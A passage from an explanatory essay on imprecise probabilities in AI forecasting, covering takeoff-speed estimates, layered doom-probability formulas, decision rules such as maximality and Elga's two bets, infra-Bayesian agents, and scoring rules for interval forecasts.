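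The paper uses a 90% interval for r of 0.727 to 2.094 from earlier work. It fits a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to that interval and obtains a probability of 0.743 that r is above 1. A log-normal with 5% of its probability on each side of the interval gives the same figure, so the paper evidently used that split.

Now suppose a forecaster accepts the interval and the equal tails but not the log-normal shape. She knows that r has a 5% chance of being below 0.727, a 90% chance of being in the interval and a 5% chance of being above 2.094. The 90% could lie entirely between 0.727 and 1, or entirely between 1 and 2.094:

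lower P(r > 1) = 0.05

upper P(r > 1) = 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95

If she is not sure about the equal tails either, the bounds are 0 and 1.

Few people would believe the distributions at these extremes. A normal distribution with the same 5% tails gives 0.84, and spreading the 90% evenly over the interval gives 0.77. But the interval alone does not rule out a distribution with most of its weight just below 1, so the forecaster needs some further reason to rule it out.

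A judgment about the median would be enough to say that takeoff is more likely than not. The research that the paper builds on has a central estimate of 1.386 for r. If the forecaster considers r at least as likely to be above that value as below it, the probability that r exceeds 1 is at least 0.5, whatever the shape of the distribution. This judgment narrows the range for that probability from 0.05–0.95 to 0.50–0.95. A critic who wants to reject "more likely than not" should therefore question the central estimate rather than the log-normal curve.

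The paper's infinite expected wait is more fragile. Ignoring random variation, the wait in months for runaway progress is

wait = 1 / (0.154 × 1.01 × (r − 1))

where 0.154 is the current monthly growth rate of software quality and 1.01 measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

| r | Wait for runaway progress |
|---|---|
| 1.386 | 17 months |
| 1.1 | 5.4 years |
| 1.01 | 54 years |
| 1.001 | 536 years |

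Values of r very close to 1 are unlikely, but they produce enormous waits. Each time we halve the distance from 1, the probability of being that close halves and the wait doubles. Every halving therefore adds about the same amount to the expected wait. We can keep halving the distance forever, so the expected wait is infinite.

The expected wait is infinite only if the distribution puts some weight on values arbitrarily close to 1. Another distribution could fit the 90% interval equally well with no weight between 1 and 1.01, and its expected wait would be at most 54 years. No conceivable evidence about AI research would distinguish the two. The infinite expectation follows mathematically from using a smooth curve, and a finite expectation calculated from a different curve would be no better founded.

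Medians and probabilities are more useful summaries than the mean because they are less sensitive to values of r so close to 1. If r is above 1, the log-normal gives a median wait of 17.3 months, a 15% chance of more than 5 years and a 7% chance of more than 10. But these figures also depend on the choice of a log-normal. A wait of over 5 years requires r to be between 1 and about 1.107. If we assume only the interval and equal tails, the probability that r is in that range, given that it is above 1, could be anything from 0 to 0.95.

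The date would still be uncertain even if r were known exactly. If r is 1.386 and each improvement doubles the quality of software, random variation alone gives a 90% range of about 10 to 32 months.

The paper also considers a version of the model in which new ideas become useful only after a fixed delay. With any such delay, however short, runaway progress in finite time is impossible for every value of r. Growth can still be extremely fast. For example, with a delay of three months and r at 1.386, the logarithm of software quality doubles about every 6.4 months. The claim that progress becomes infinite on some date therefore depends on there being no delay. Very rapid acceleration, which is what matters for policy, does not require that assumption. The paper describes its numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

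### Four layers of protection

Estimates of risk often multiply the probabilities of several steps. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways for humanity to survive. Scientific barriers could prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, or a ban on research could. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals may not lead it to destroy humanity (alignment), or people may be able to detect and disable the systems that would (oversight). AI destroys humanity only if all four protections fail:

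P(doom) = P(no barrier) × P(no ban, given no barrier) × P(no alignment, given neither) × P(no oversight, given none of the others)

If each of these probabilities is 0.5, the result is 0.0625.

Each probability supposes that the earlier layers have failed, so multiplying them does not require the layers to be independent. If 0.5 were instead each layer's overall probability of failure, and nobody knew how the failures were related, the probability that all four fail could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

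The formula still works if a forecaster can give only a range for each conditional probability. She multiplies the four lower ends to get the lower bound and the four upper ends to get the upper one.

| Chance that each layer fails, given earlier failures | P(doom) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.026 to 0.13 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.008 to 0.24 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.0001 to 0.66 |

Modest uncertainty about each layer's chance of failing becomes large uncertainty about the product. If the chance for each of the four layers ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the upper bound on the risk is about 30 times the lower. Some conclusions are still easy to defend. The risk is above 1% if every layer has at least a 0.32 chance of failing, given the earlier failures, and below 50% if none has more than a 0.84 chance. People who disagree about the exact figures might well agree on those limits.

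A probability of 0.5 for each layer may seem a natural choice for someone who knows nothing about them. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on an earlier version of the paper, argues that this underestimates the risk. Some methods of oversight would use AI to monitor AI, and these require the AI to be aligned. They cannot work if alignment has already failed. If oversight had a 0.5 chance of success, divided equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that do not, only 0.25 would remain:

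P(doom) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 0.094

The increase from 0.0625 to 0.094 is 50%, though Grossi calls it roughly 33%. Adding a third group of methods, which work only if there is a ban, raises the result to 0.104.

The answer depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities, as it did with takeoff duration and speed. But Grossi's example changes the meaning of the original 0.5. In the formula, 0.5 is the chance that oversight fails given that alignment has failed, so a careful forecaster would already have excluded methods that need aligned AI. The example is a good warning that people easily forget this condition, but it does not show that everyone who says 0.5 should change it to 0.75.

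The layers can also affect one another through people's attempts to build them. Grossi suggests that a frightening accident might lead governments to try to ban AI research. If funding dried up but AI became powerful anyway by improving itself, oversight methods might be out of date. Suppose oversight has a 0.5 chance of failing if nobody tried a ban and a 0.8 chance if a ban was tried and failed. With 0.5 for the other layers, P(doom) lies between 0.0625 and 0.10, depending on how likely such an attempt is. The formula can represent this only if the forecaster remembers that "no ban" includes both failed attempts and no attempt.

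There may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Adding one more layer with a 0.5 chance of failing would halve the risk to 0.031, and adding four would reduce it to 0.004. Grossi concludes that we have no sensible basis for giving the unknown layers a number or even a range, and so probably none for P(doom) either. This goes too far, because placing the unknown layers last only multiplies the known product by some figure between 0 and 1. The result could be arbitrarily close to 0, but it cannot exceed the original 0.0625.

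### Which average?

Putting probabilities on the layer probabilities themselves can cause problems, as an older dispute shows. Bates's 2022 contest essay, *Dissolving AI Risk*, put the best estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 1.6%. But the essay's main point was that "means are misleading" when several uncertain conditional probabilities are multiplied, and Bates preferred to say that the risk was more likely than not below 3%.

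Suppose, for example, that each of the four layers has either a 0.1 or a 0.9 chance of failing, with equal weight on both, and that the four are independent. There are 16 equally likely combinations. In 11 of them, at least two layers have a 0.1 chance of failing, so the risk that all four fail is below 1%. In one combination, every layer has a 0.9 chance of failing and the risk is 66%. The arithmetic average of the 16 risks is 6.25%, but the geometric average, which multiplies the values and takes the sixteenth root, is 0.8%.

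Readers of the essay disputed whether to use the arithmetic or the geometric average. If the weights are right, the arithmetic average is the probability of a catastrophe, because it fully includes the risk from a small chance of a very dangerous world. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use it. The geometric average describes a more typical combination. "The risk is probably below 1%" is true of the 16 cases, but it does not mean that the probability of catastrophe is below 1%.

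The arithmetic average of 6.25% assumes that the uncertainties about the layers are independent, which the original formula did not need to assume. If the same facts about AI instead make all the layers strong or all of them weak, only two combinations remain, with risks of 0.01% and 66%, and the arithmetic average rises to 33%. The geometric average is 0.8% in both cases. The interval from 0.01% to 66% contains both arithmetic averages, so a forecaster who can't say whether her uncertainties about the layers are related should be wary of reporting any average without that interval.

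### Timelines for different events

Published timelines differ partly because they concern different capabilities. For example, Lifland's median for the full automation of coding was mid-2032, while the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

A p-box for "advanced AI" drawn around the outer edges of these forecasts would combine predictions of different events. Its medians would run from 2032 to 2116, but the two latest medians come from one survey and differ because the questions were different. Even if all forecasters agreed on when each event would happen, the box would still cover a range of dates.

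If one p-box covered several events, its width would mix people's ignorance with their choice of question. An analyst needs a separate p-box for each event, and has to check the definitions even when estimates use the same name for the event. For example, Gan defines the start of takeoff as AI that automates machine-learning engineering in the paper on racing laboratories, but as AI that fully automates software engineering in the paper on guarantees. These two kinds of AI might arrive at different times.

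Separate boxes can still constrain each other. If one capability cannot arrive before another, the later one can't have a higher probability of arriving by any date. An analyst can also combine a forecast of when takeoff will start with one of how long it will last. Lifland's median for automated coding is mid-2032, and the shortest of the AI Futures Project's 90th percentiles for takeoff is 3.6 years. If both figures are right, AI that outperforms top experts arrives by early 2036 with a probability of at least

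0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.4

This bound does not assume that the start and length of takeoff are independent. With the longest 90th percentile for takeoff length, 15.5 years, the same probability of 0.4 is not guaranteed until about the start of 2048. The forecasts date from different months and may not describe one consistent view, so these figures mainly illustrate the method. They also show that uncertainty about how slow takeoff could be moves the guaranteed date by 12 years, even with the automated coding forecast held fixed.

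### A broad distribution or no median

A forecaster with weak evidence about a single event could give one very broad distribution, as Lifland does for automated coding. Anthony DiGiovanni's objection to precise best guesses points to a different response, in which someone with no good reason to choose between 2030 and 2040 as a median would decline to name one.

A forecast can be informative about dates without specifying a median. The earlier p-box for AI that can automate AI research does not determine the median, but its lower bound on the probability of arrival by 2035 is 0.4. A government that would act on a one-in-three chance of arrival by then therefore has enough information to act.

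The two approaches differ if the government would act only if the probability were above one half. A single distribution always gives a yes or a no, even if a slightly different distribution that fits the evidence equally well would reverse it. The p-box gives no answer because its range, 0.4 to 0.8, includes values on both sides of one half.

A forecaster who rejects a median still has to defend some probability bounds, such as the 0.4 for arrival by 2035. Otherwise her forecast is vacuous and can't be used to judge whether arrival is more likely next year or next century.

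## How can someone decide when the risk is an interval?

Suppose a government can pay 10 for a precaution that removes a possible loss of 100. If the loss has a single probability p, doing nothing has an expected cost of 100p, so the precaution is worth buying whenever p is above 0.1. The invented model of arrival and takeoff gave intervals instead. With only takeoff imprecise, the interval was 0.31 to 0.65, which is entirely above 0.1, so the precaution is worth buying. With only arrival imprecise, it was 0.04 to 0.82, which includes values on both sides of 0.1, so the government needs a rule for comparing options when their expected costs are ranges.

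### Five rules

Let f and g be the payoffs of two options, with costs counted as negative payoffs. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules that use the lower and upper expectations of such payoffs.

Under worst-case expectation, which decision theorists call gamma-maximin, the government chooses the option with the highest value of

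lower E(f)

The Hurwicz rule, which takes its name from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the worst and best expectations. The government picks a weight α between 0 and 1 for the worst case and chooses the option with the highest value of

α × lower E(f) + (1 − α) × upper E(f)

The other three rules only reject options, so several may remain. Under interval dominance, the government rejects f if the worst expectation of some other option g is better than the best expectation of f:

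lower E(g) > upper E(f)

Under maximality, it rejects f if some g has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the credal set:

lower E(g − f) > 0

Under E-admissibility, it keeps f only if f is the best option under at least one distribution p in the set:

E(f) under p ≥ E(g) under p, for every option g

Buying the precaution always has a payoff of −10. If the risk is 0.31 to 0.65, doing nothing has an expected payoff between −65 and −31, so the government buys under all five rules.

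If the risk is 0.04 to 0.82, doing nothing has an expected payoff between −82 and −4. The worst case favours the precaution, since −10 is better than −82. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility all permit both options, because doing nothing is better if the risk is below 0.1 and worse if it is above. The Hurwicz value of doing nothing is

α × (−82) + (1 − α) × (−4) = −4 − 78α

This is worse than −10 when α is above 6/78, or about 0.08. The government therefore does not have to choose an exact α. It should buy the precaution if it gives the worst case more weight than that.

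The three rejection rules give different results when there are more options. Suppose the government could also buy a weak measure or a half measure, and the risk is still 0.04 to 0.82.

| Option | Price | Remaining loss in a disaster | Expected cost | Rejection rules that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 4 to 82 | All three |
| Weak measure | 5 | 80 | 8.2 to 70.6 | Interval dominance |
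| Half measure | 6 | 50 | 8 to 47 | Interval dominance, maximality |
| Full precaution | 10 | 0 | 10 | All three |

The weak measure survives interval dominance because its expected cost could be as low as 8.2, and no other option's expected cost is certain to be lower. But the half measure has a lower expected cost than the weak measure at every risk in the interval, so the weak measure fails maximality. The half measure fails E-admissibility because some other option always has a lower expected cost. Full precaution does if the risk is above 0.08, and doing nothing does if it is below 0.12.

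Troffaes uses a similar case to argue that maximality is too lenient. If the government tossed a fair coin to choose between the full precaution and doing nothing, its expected cost would be 5 + 50p. The half measure costs 6 + 50p, which is more for every p. This is a good argument if only expected cost matters, but few governments would want to defend choosing by coin toss in public.

Someone who chooses the option with the highest worst-case expectation can end up with one that isn't the best at any probability in the interval. In Troffaes's example, the chance that a coin lands heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. A sure gain of 2.35 has the highest worst-case expectation of the six options. But a bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails has a higher expectation than the sure gain if the chance of heads is above 0.35, and so does a bet that pays 4 on tails if the chance of heads is below about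 0.41.

The worst-case rule can also be very expensive. If the risk is between 0.04 and 0.82, the government would pay up to 82 for the precaution, and if it is between 0 and 1, the government would pay up to 100. Troffaes points out that the rule usually gives a single answer even when the decision-maker knows nothing about the risk, whereas the three rejection rules leave fewer options as knowledge improves.

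### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that no rule of this kind is acceptable, and that a perfectly rational person would therefore have precise probabilities. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) considers someone whose probability for some event, such as rain tomorrow, is the interval from 0.1 to 0.8. She knows that she will receive two offers, one straight after the other:

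| | If it rains | If it does not | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 | $5 |

Her view about the rain will not change between the offers, and she cares only about money. The expected gain from each bet could be positive or negative, so the three rejection rules permit her to refuse A and then B. If she refuses both, she ends up with nothing, although accepting both would have guaranteed her $5.

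Someone with a precise probability would never refuse both bets, because she would refuse A only if her probability of rain were at least 0.6, and B only if it were at most 0.4. Elga assumes that a rational person accepts at least one of the bets, and admits he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees.

A stricter rule could force her to accept one. For example, she could bet according to the midpoint of her interval, 0.45, which amounts to the Hurwicz rule with α at 0.5. But a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to her, and Elga objects that evidence too vague to support an exact probability cannot support an exact price either. The midpoint rule can also lead her into a certain loss. Suppose she has no idea which of three laboratories will be the first to automate AI research, so her interval for each is 0 to 1. Judging the tickets separately, she would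 pay $50 for a $100 ticket on each laboratory, and spend $150 to win at most $100.

### Replies to Elga

One reply is that a person who uses worst-case expectation and looks ahead will accept both bets. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because the two together guarantee her $5. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B, because B alone has a worst expectation of −$7.50. Her choice at the first offer is therefore between $5 and nothing. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that such a person always takes at least one bet, whatever her interval, if she is certain she will choose rationally, remember her first choice and keep the same beliefs. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) accepts that the original argument does not refute this rule.

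The drawback is that she will sometimes pay to avoid information. In the dilation example, a witness's report turns a probability of exactly 0.5 for a fair coin into an interval from 0 to 1. A bet that wins $15 if the coin landed heads and loses $10 if it landed tails is worth $2.50 to her before the report. After either report, its worst expectation is −$10, so she will refuse it. She would therefore pay up to $2.50 not to hear the witness.

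She also changes her plans predictably. Before the report, the plan to accept the bet whatever the witness says has an expected gain of $2.50 under every distribution in her set. After the report, she abandons that plan, whichever report she gets.

Another reply is to keep the permissive rules and accept that someone may refuse both bets. Isaac Levi held that a person need not use the same distribution for two separate choices. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) also argues that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. This reply is somewhat persuasive because she never gets to choose between "both" and "neither". If someone offered her all four combinations at once, all five rules would rule out "neither", since "both" pays $5 more whatever the weather. But defenders of the permissive rules must still accept that a rational person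 can knowingly miss a certain gain.

A government can often avoid the problem by considering related decisions together. If one project is worthwhile only in a fast takeoff and another only in a slow one, the government should compare doing both, only the first, only the second, or neither before it rejects either project.

When the offers do come separately, she could instead commit to a plan. Anyone who refuses A would have to plan to accept B and then do so. Elga objects by comparing two people with the same beliefs, one who has refused A and one who was never offered it. Both care only about money, and accepting B would have the same consequences for both, so it is hard to see why only the first must accept. The objection also applies to a rule under which the sequence of refusals is irrational but neither refusal is. Some philosophers answer that keeping to a plan can be rational because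 people who do so end up better off, but they then have to explain why a past choice matters when it no longer affects any outcome.

She could also let her choices change her beliefs, so that refusing A would narrow her probability interval for rain to 0.6–0.8. She would then accept B. But as Elga notes, someone who was free to wear either a raincoat or a suede jacket would then become confident of rain merely by putting on the raincoat.

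*A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud 2013) gives another rule that handles the two bets correctly, but then presents a more elaborate puzzle that is harder for people with imprecise probabilities to escape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley later argued that this rule and two other recent proposals struggle with a version of Ellsberg's urn, one of the cases that motivated imprecise probabilities.

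The encyclopedia's article adds that even if every decision rule failed, people could still have imprecise beliefs. It compares beliefs with values. Someone who cannot rank two careers may also make a poor series of choices, but that doesn't prove the careers are comparable. This seems right about belief, but it is little help to a government that has to choose.

### Do permissive rules leave too much undecided?

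Jon Williamson objects that a person who cannot compare her options will be unable to decide. Defenders reply that permitting both options correctly reflects evidence that favours neither. If the risk is between 0.04 and 0.82, recommending a single option would require something beyond the evidence, such as an attitude to bad outcomes.

The objection is more serious when the credal set is so wide that maximality permits almost every action. Some people who want to do as much good as possible worry that their ignorance of remote consequences leaves them with no impartial reason to prefer any action to another. That worry depends on imprecise probabilities, so a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used Elga's paper to reject it. But two people who both follow Elga could choose different probabilities and reach opposite decisions.

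A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* would first try giving one probability with notes on how sensitive it is to changes. For the precaution, the forecaster might report 0.43, the result with both inputs precise, and add that it could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.82 without the arrival distribution. This contains nearly the same information as the interval, but the government would decide using 0.43 alone unless it adopted a further rule about sensitive probabilities.

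Under Levi's own rule, the decision-maker first finds the E-admissible options and then chooses among them by a separate standard, such as which has the best worst case. In the example with four options, doing nothing and the full precaution are E-admissible, and the full precaution has the better worst case. The second standard has to come from the decision-maker's values, so two governments with the same credal set could reasonably act differently.

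Forcing people to choose can also hide that they have no preference. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider an AI assistant that learns what a person wants from her choices. If she has to pick between two options she cannot compare, she may pick differently the next time, and the assistant will treat her as partly irrational. They conclude that such systems should allow incomplete preferences.

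### Robust decision making and info-gap analysis

Decision-makers can also compare plans without using probabilities. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed one method, robust decision making, in their 2003 work. The analyst starts with a plan, simulates it in thousands of possible futures, and looks for what the failures have in common. She then revises the plan to deal with those failures and repeats the test.

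For the 6 years of safety work in the invented model, she might revise the plan to add researchers if AI that can automate AI research arrives within 3 years. The revised plan would still fail in some futures, and the government could then see how much it would cost to make the plan succeed in more of them.

Analysts often compare plans by regret, which is the difference between a plan's result and the best result available in the same future. If there is a disaster, doing nothing costs 100 and the precaution costs 10, so doing nothing has a regret of 90. If there is no disaster, buying the precaution has a regret of 10. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret therefore buys the precaution, and it can decide this without a probability of disaster.

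Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate and a requirement that the plan has to meet. The analyst then asks how wrong the estimate could be before the plan fails:

robustness = the largest h for which the plan meets the requirement at every value within h of the estimate

Suppose AI able to automate AI research arrives in 3 years and the best estimate of takeoff duration is 5 years. Safety work must finish before takeoff ends. Work that takes 6 years finishes in time if takeoff lasts at least 3 years, so the plan tolerates an error of 2 years in the estimate. With extra staff, the work takes 5 years and the plan tolerates an error of 3 years.

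The growing ranges around the estimate resemble the nested ranges of a possibility distribution, but the analyst does not say how confident she is in any of them. She therefore cannot say how much safer the extra year makes the second plan. If takeoff lasts six months, both plans fail. Moshe Sniedovich objects that under deep uncertainty the best estimate may be far from the truth, so a test that works outwards from it may miss the futures that matter.

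The rules for credal sets compare expected payoffs, so evidence about probabilities can change the decision even if the list of possible futures stays the same. Robust decision making and info-gap analysis compare results in particular futures. They suit a forecaster who cannot defend any probability bounds, but if she can defend some, they ignore useful evidence. They also require her to judge which futures to run, what counts as failure and where to start.

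Analysts who use robust decision making sometimes introduce probabilities only at the end, when they ask how likely the bad futures would have to be to justify a different plan. For the precaution, that threshold is 10%. A government whose evidence supports only "4% to 82%" still can't tell whether the precaution is justified, because the range extends both below and above 10%.

### Learning agents that plan for the worst case

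Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true description of the world. Such an agent follows the worst-case rule by choosing the policy with the highest lower expectation. Its update rule is intended to keep its choices consistent with its earlier plans as it learns new information.

The bet on the fair coin shows how the update works. Let b be the unknown chance that the other coin lands heads. Accepting the bet adds 12.5b − 5 to the expected gain through the cases in which the coins match, and 7.5 − 12.5b through the cases in which they differ. An ordinary worst-case agent that hears "match" forgets the second amount. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps it in the calculation:

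accept after a match: (12.5b − 5) + (7.5 − 12.5b) = 2.5

refuse after a match: 0 + (7.5 − 12.5b), which could be as low as −5

The agent therefore accepts, as it planned. This has the same drawback that Elga pointed out for plans, because the agent's choice depends on what it would have gained in a case it now knows did not happen.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent. They tested it mainly on "bandits", games in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms and receives a reward. When they gave it a single probability distribution instead of a set, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four such games.

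In another game, the first arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process could change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. Its average reward could fall short of the other arm's by at most 0.3 per pull, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always pulled the first arm. Each Bayesian agent it was compared with was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who spread her probability evenly over the ranges would also have chosen the second arm, so this game does not show that precise probabilities lead to worse choices.

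In the most informative game, the agent had to learn which of two arms gave a reward with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the arm that gave rewards more often was also a trap, with a small chance of a reward of −1,000. In a "safe" world, there was no trap. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while each Bayesian agent assigned an exact one. Regret here is how much less total expected reward an agent received than one that knew the true world.

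| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian who believes 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian who believes 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian who believes 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent that was badly wrong about the risk, but no better than one that was right. When nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. Pulling the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 on average, so this is equivalent to pulling it about 99 times. Bayesian agents that explored partly at random had similar catastrophe rates when they were badly wrong about the risk.

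The Bayesian's belief had to be very wrong to cause the failure. The reported regrets imply that in a risky world the trap had about a 1% chance of going off at each pull, for an average loss of 10 per pull. The better-paying arm gained only 0.4 per pull. A Bayesian who knew which arm was which would therefore have avoided it if she thought the chance of a risky world was above 0.4/10, or 4%. A rough guess of 20% or 50% would have protected her as well as the worst-case rule did.

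The agent also faced Newcomb's problem, in which the contents of a box depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. The agent chose the best policy at every level of the predictor's accuracy, but it already knew that accuracy and the payoffs. The test was therefore about how decisions affect the world rather than how to act on an interval.

Aryal and colleagues limit their claims to small problems with a finite number of outcomes, in which one action has no lasting effect on the next. Human policy on AI differs from these problems in ways that matter more than size. The experimenters gave the agent the correct list of possible worlds and the exact size of every loss, whereas people disagree about both. The agent could pull an arm many times, but a government may face a takeoff only once. The agent was cautious only because its list included the risky world. If the experimenters had left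 that world out, the worst-case rule would have led the agent to the trap.

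## Can an imprecise forecast be scored, and does precision improve accuracy?

Someone who forecasts with single probabilities can find out how good they were. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't,

penalty = (p − y)²

A forecast of 0.6 costs 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is 0.6 but reports some other figure, q. Her expected penalty is

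0.6 × (1 − q)² + 0.4 × q² = 0.24 + (q − 0.6)²

The last term is zero only if q is 0.6, so she does best by being honest. If she said 0.9 to sound more confident, her expected penalty would rise from 0.24 to 0.33. This works because the penalty squares the error. If the penalty were the distance between q and y, her expected penalty would be 0.6 − 0.2q, and she would do best by claiming to be certain.

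Statisticians call a score strictly proper if an honest forecast has a lower expected penalty than any other. One example is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns probability 0 to an event that then happens.

Interval forecasts are harder to score than single probabilities because an interval of "0 to 1" is never wrong but gives no information. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a series of interval forecasts as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. By this definition, ten forecasts of "0.2 to 0.5" are calibrated if between two and five of the events happen, but ten forecasts of "0 to 1" are calibrated however many happen.

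We could try applying the Brier score to one probability from each interval, but none of the obvious choices works.

| Probability scored | Penalty for "0 to 1" | Penalty for 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst in the interval | 1 | 0.25 | An interval never beats a single probability inside it |
| The best in the interval | 0 | 0.25 | Everyone should say "0 to 1" |
| The midpoint | 0.25 | 0.25 | Width makes no difference |

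*Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities for a Medical Expert System* uses a method like the third, converting imprecise judgments into precise ones before applying the Brier score. This tests the converted figures but can't show whether the doctors were right to give imprecise judgments.

### The impossibility results

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) proved in *Forecasting with imprecise probabilities* that no real-valued score for imprecise forecasts can be strictly proper if it also meets some modest conditions. A coin example in Schoenfield's *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (2017) helps to explain why. All we know about the coin is that its chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95, and many defenders of imprecise probability think our credence in heads should therefore be exactly that interval.

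Heads and tails are symmetrical here, so suppose the interval gets the same penalty whichever way the coin lands. A forecast of 0.5 always gets a penalty of 0.25. If the interval's penalty is higher, 0.5 always scores better. If it is lower, the interval always scores better, and nobody should forecast 0.5 even for a coin they know to be fair. If it is exactly 0.25, the two forecasts always score equally well, and accuracy is no reason to prefer the interval.

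Schoenfield proves that every interval for a single event has a precise rival that is never less accurate. The proof makes three assumptions about the score:

- It is a number from 0 to 1, and both extremes occur.
- For precise forecasts, it gives the extreme values to complete certainty in what is true or false, and it changes only slightly when the probabilities change slightly.
- No forecast that obeys the laws of probability does worse than another in one outcome without doing better in some other outcome.

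She adds the principle that nobody can be required to hold one view if another is never less accurate. So someone who thinks accuracy is the only aim of belief can't also think that the mystery coin requires an interval. She argues that the requirement still fails if scores are made up of several numbers. But a defender of intervals can reply that matching beliefs to the evidence matters for its own sake, which seems reasonable.

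 The reply rejects the view that accuracy is all that matters and leaves the proof itself untouched.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring imprecise credences*, give a more general version, in which allowing imprecise beliefs conflicts with five assumptions taken together:

- Extensionality: the penalty depends only on the forecast and on what happens.
- Continuity: similar forecasts get similar penalties.
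- Quantifiability: the penalty is a single number, 0 or more.
- Admissibility: if one forecast is at least as accurate as another whatever happens, anyone who considers the second reasonable must consider the first reasonable too.
- Strict immodesty: a rational person considers only her own forecast reasonable.

In the coin example, if the interval and 0.5 always get the same penalty, admissibility requires someone who holds the interval to consider 0.5 reasonable too, but strict immodesty forbids this.

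Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would give up strict immodesty. This condition is demanding even for precise forecasts, since someone who gives rain a probability of 0.9 would have to consider 0.901 irrational. They keep the weaker condition that a rational person considers her own forecast reasonable. The philosopher James Joyce, who defends both imprecise beliefs and the view that beliefs should aim at accuracy, would instead give up measuring accuracy with a single number.

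*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that a score can guarantee that an honest forecast does at least as well as any other under every distribution in the forecaster's set only if the score is the same for all forecasts. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing. Her set includes certainty that the event will happen and certainty that it won't, so "0 to 1" must score at least as well as 0.6 whether or not the event happens. But someone who believes 0.6 must also do at least as well by saying 0.6 as by saying "0 to 1". Both conditions hold only if the two forecasts always get the same score.

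### Scores tied to a decision

In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) score a forecast by the losses of someone who uses the worst-case rule to act on it. A government following this rule would buy the earlier precaution, which costs 10 and removes a possible loss of 100, whether the forecast was "0.04 to 0.82", "0 to 1" or a single probability of 0.82. All three forecasts therefore get a penalty of 10.

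The forecasts lead to different choices in other decisions. Suppose a project costs 3 and pays 100 if the event happens. With a lower probability of 0.04, the project gains at least 1 on average, so the government invests. If the forecaster says "0 to 1", the government doesn't invest. Fröhlich and Williamson imagine a process whose chances can vary within a set, and judge each forecast by the worst average loss that the process could cause. By this measure, reporting the true set is never worse than reporting another, and for any genuinely different set, reporting the true one is strictly better in some decision.

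They also show that when the decision is known in advance, a single well-chosen distribution does as well as any set, under a technical condition. Imprecise forecasts are therefore most useful when the forecaster doesn't know who will use them or for what, as is usually the case with published forecasts of AI risk.

Singh and colleagues obtain a strictly proper score by using a random weight. The decision-maker announces that she will turn the interval into a single probability by taking a weighted average of its two ends, but she draws the weight only after receiving the forecast. Suppose she draws it uniformly between 0 and 1 and applies the Brier score to the resulting probability. A forecaster who believes "0.2 to 0.5" would then face the following penalties.

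| Report | Expected penalty above that of an honest report |
|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.0075 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.063 |

These figures assume that the forecaster applies the same random weight to her own beliefs when she works out what to expect. The method depends on this assumption, which is open to question. A cautious forecaster might look at her worst case instead, which could change her best report.

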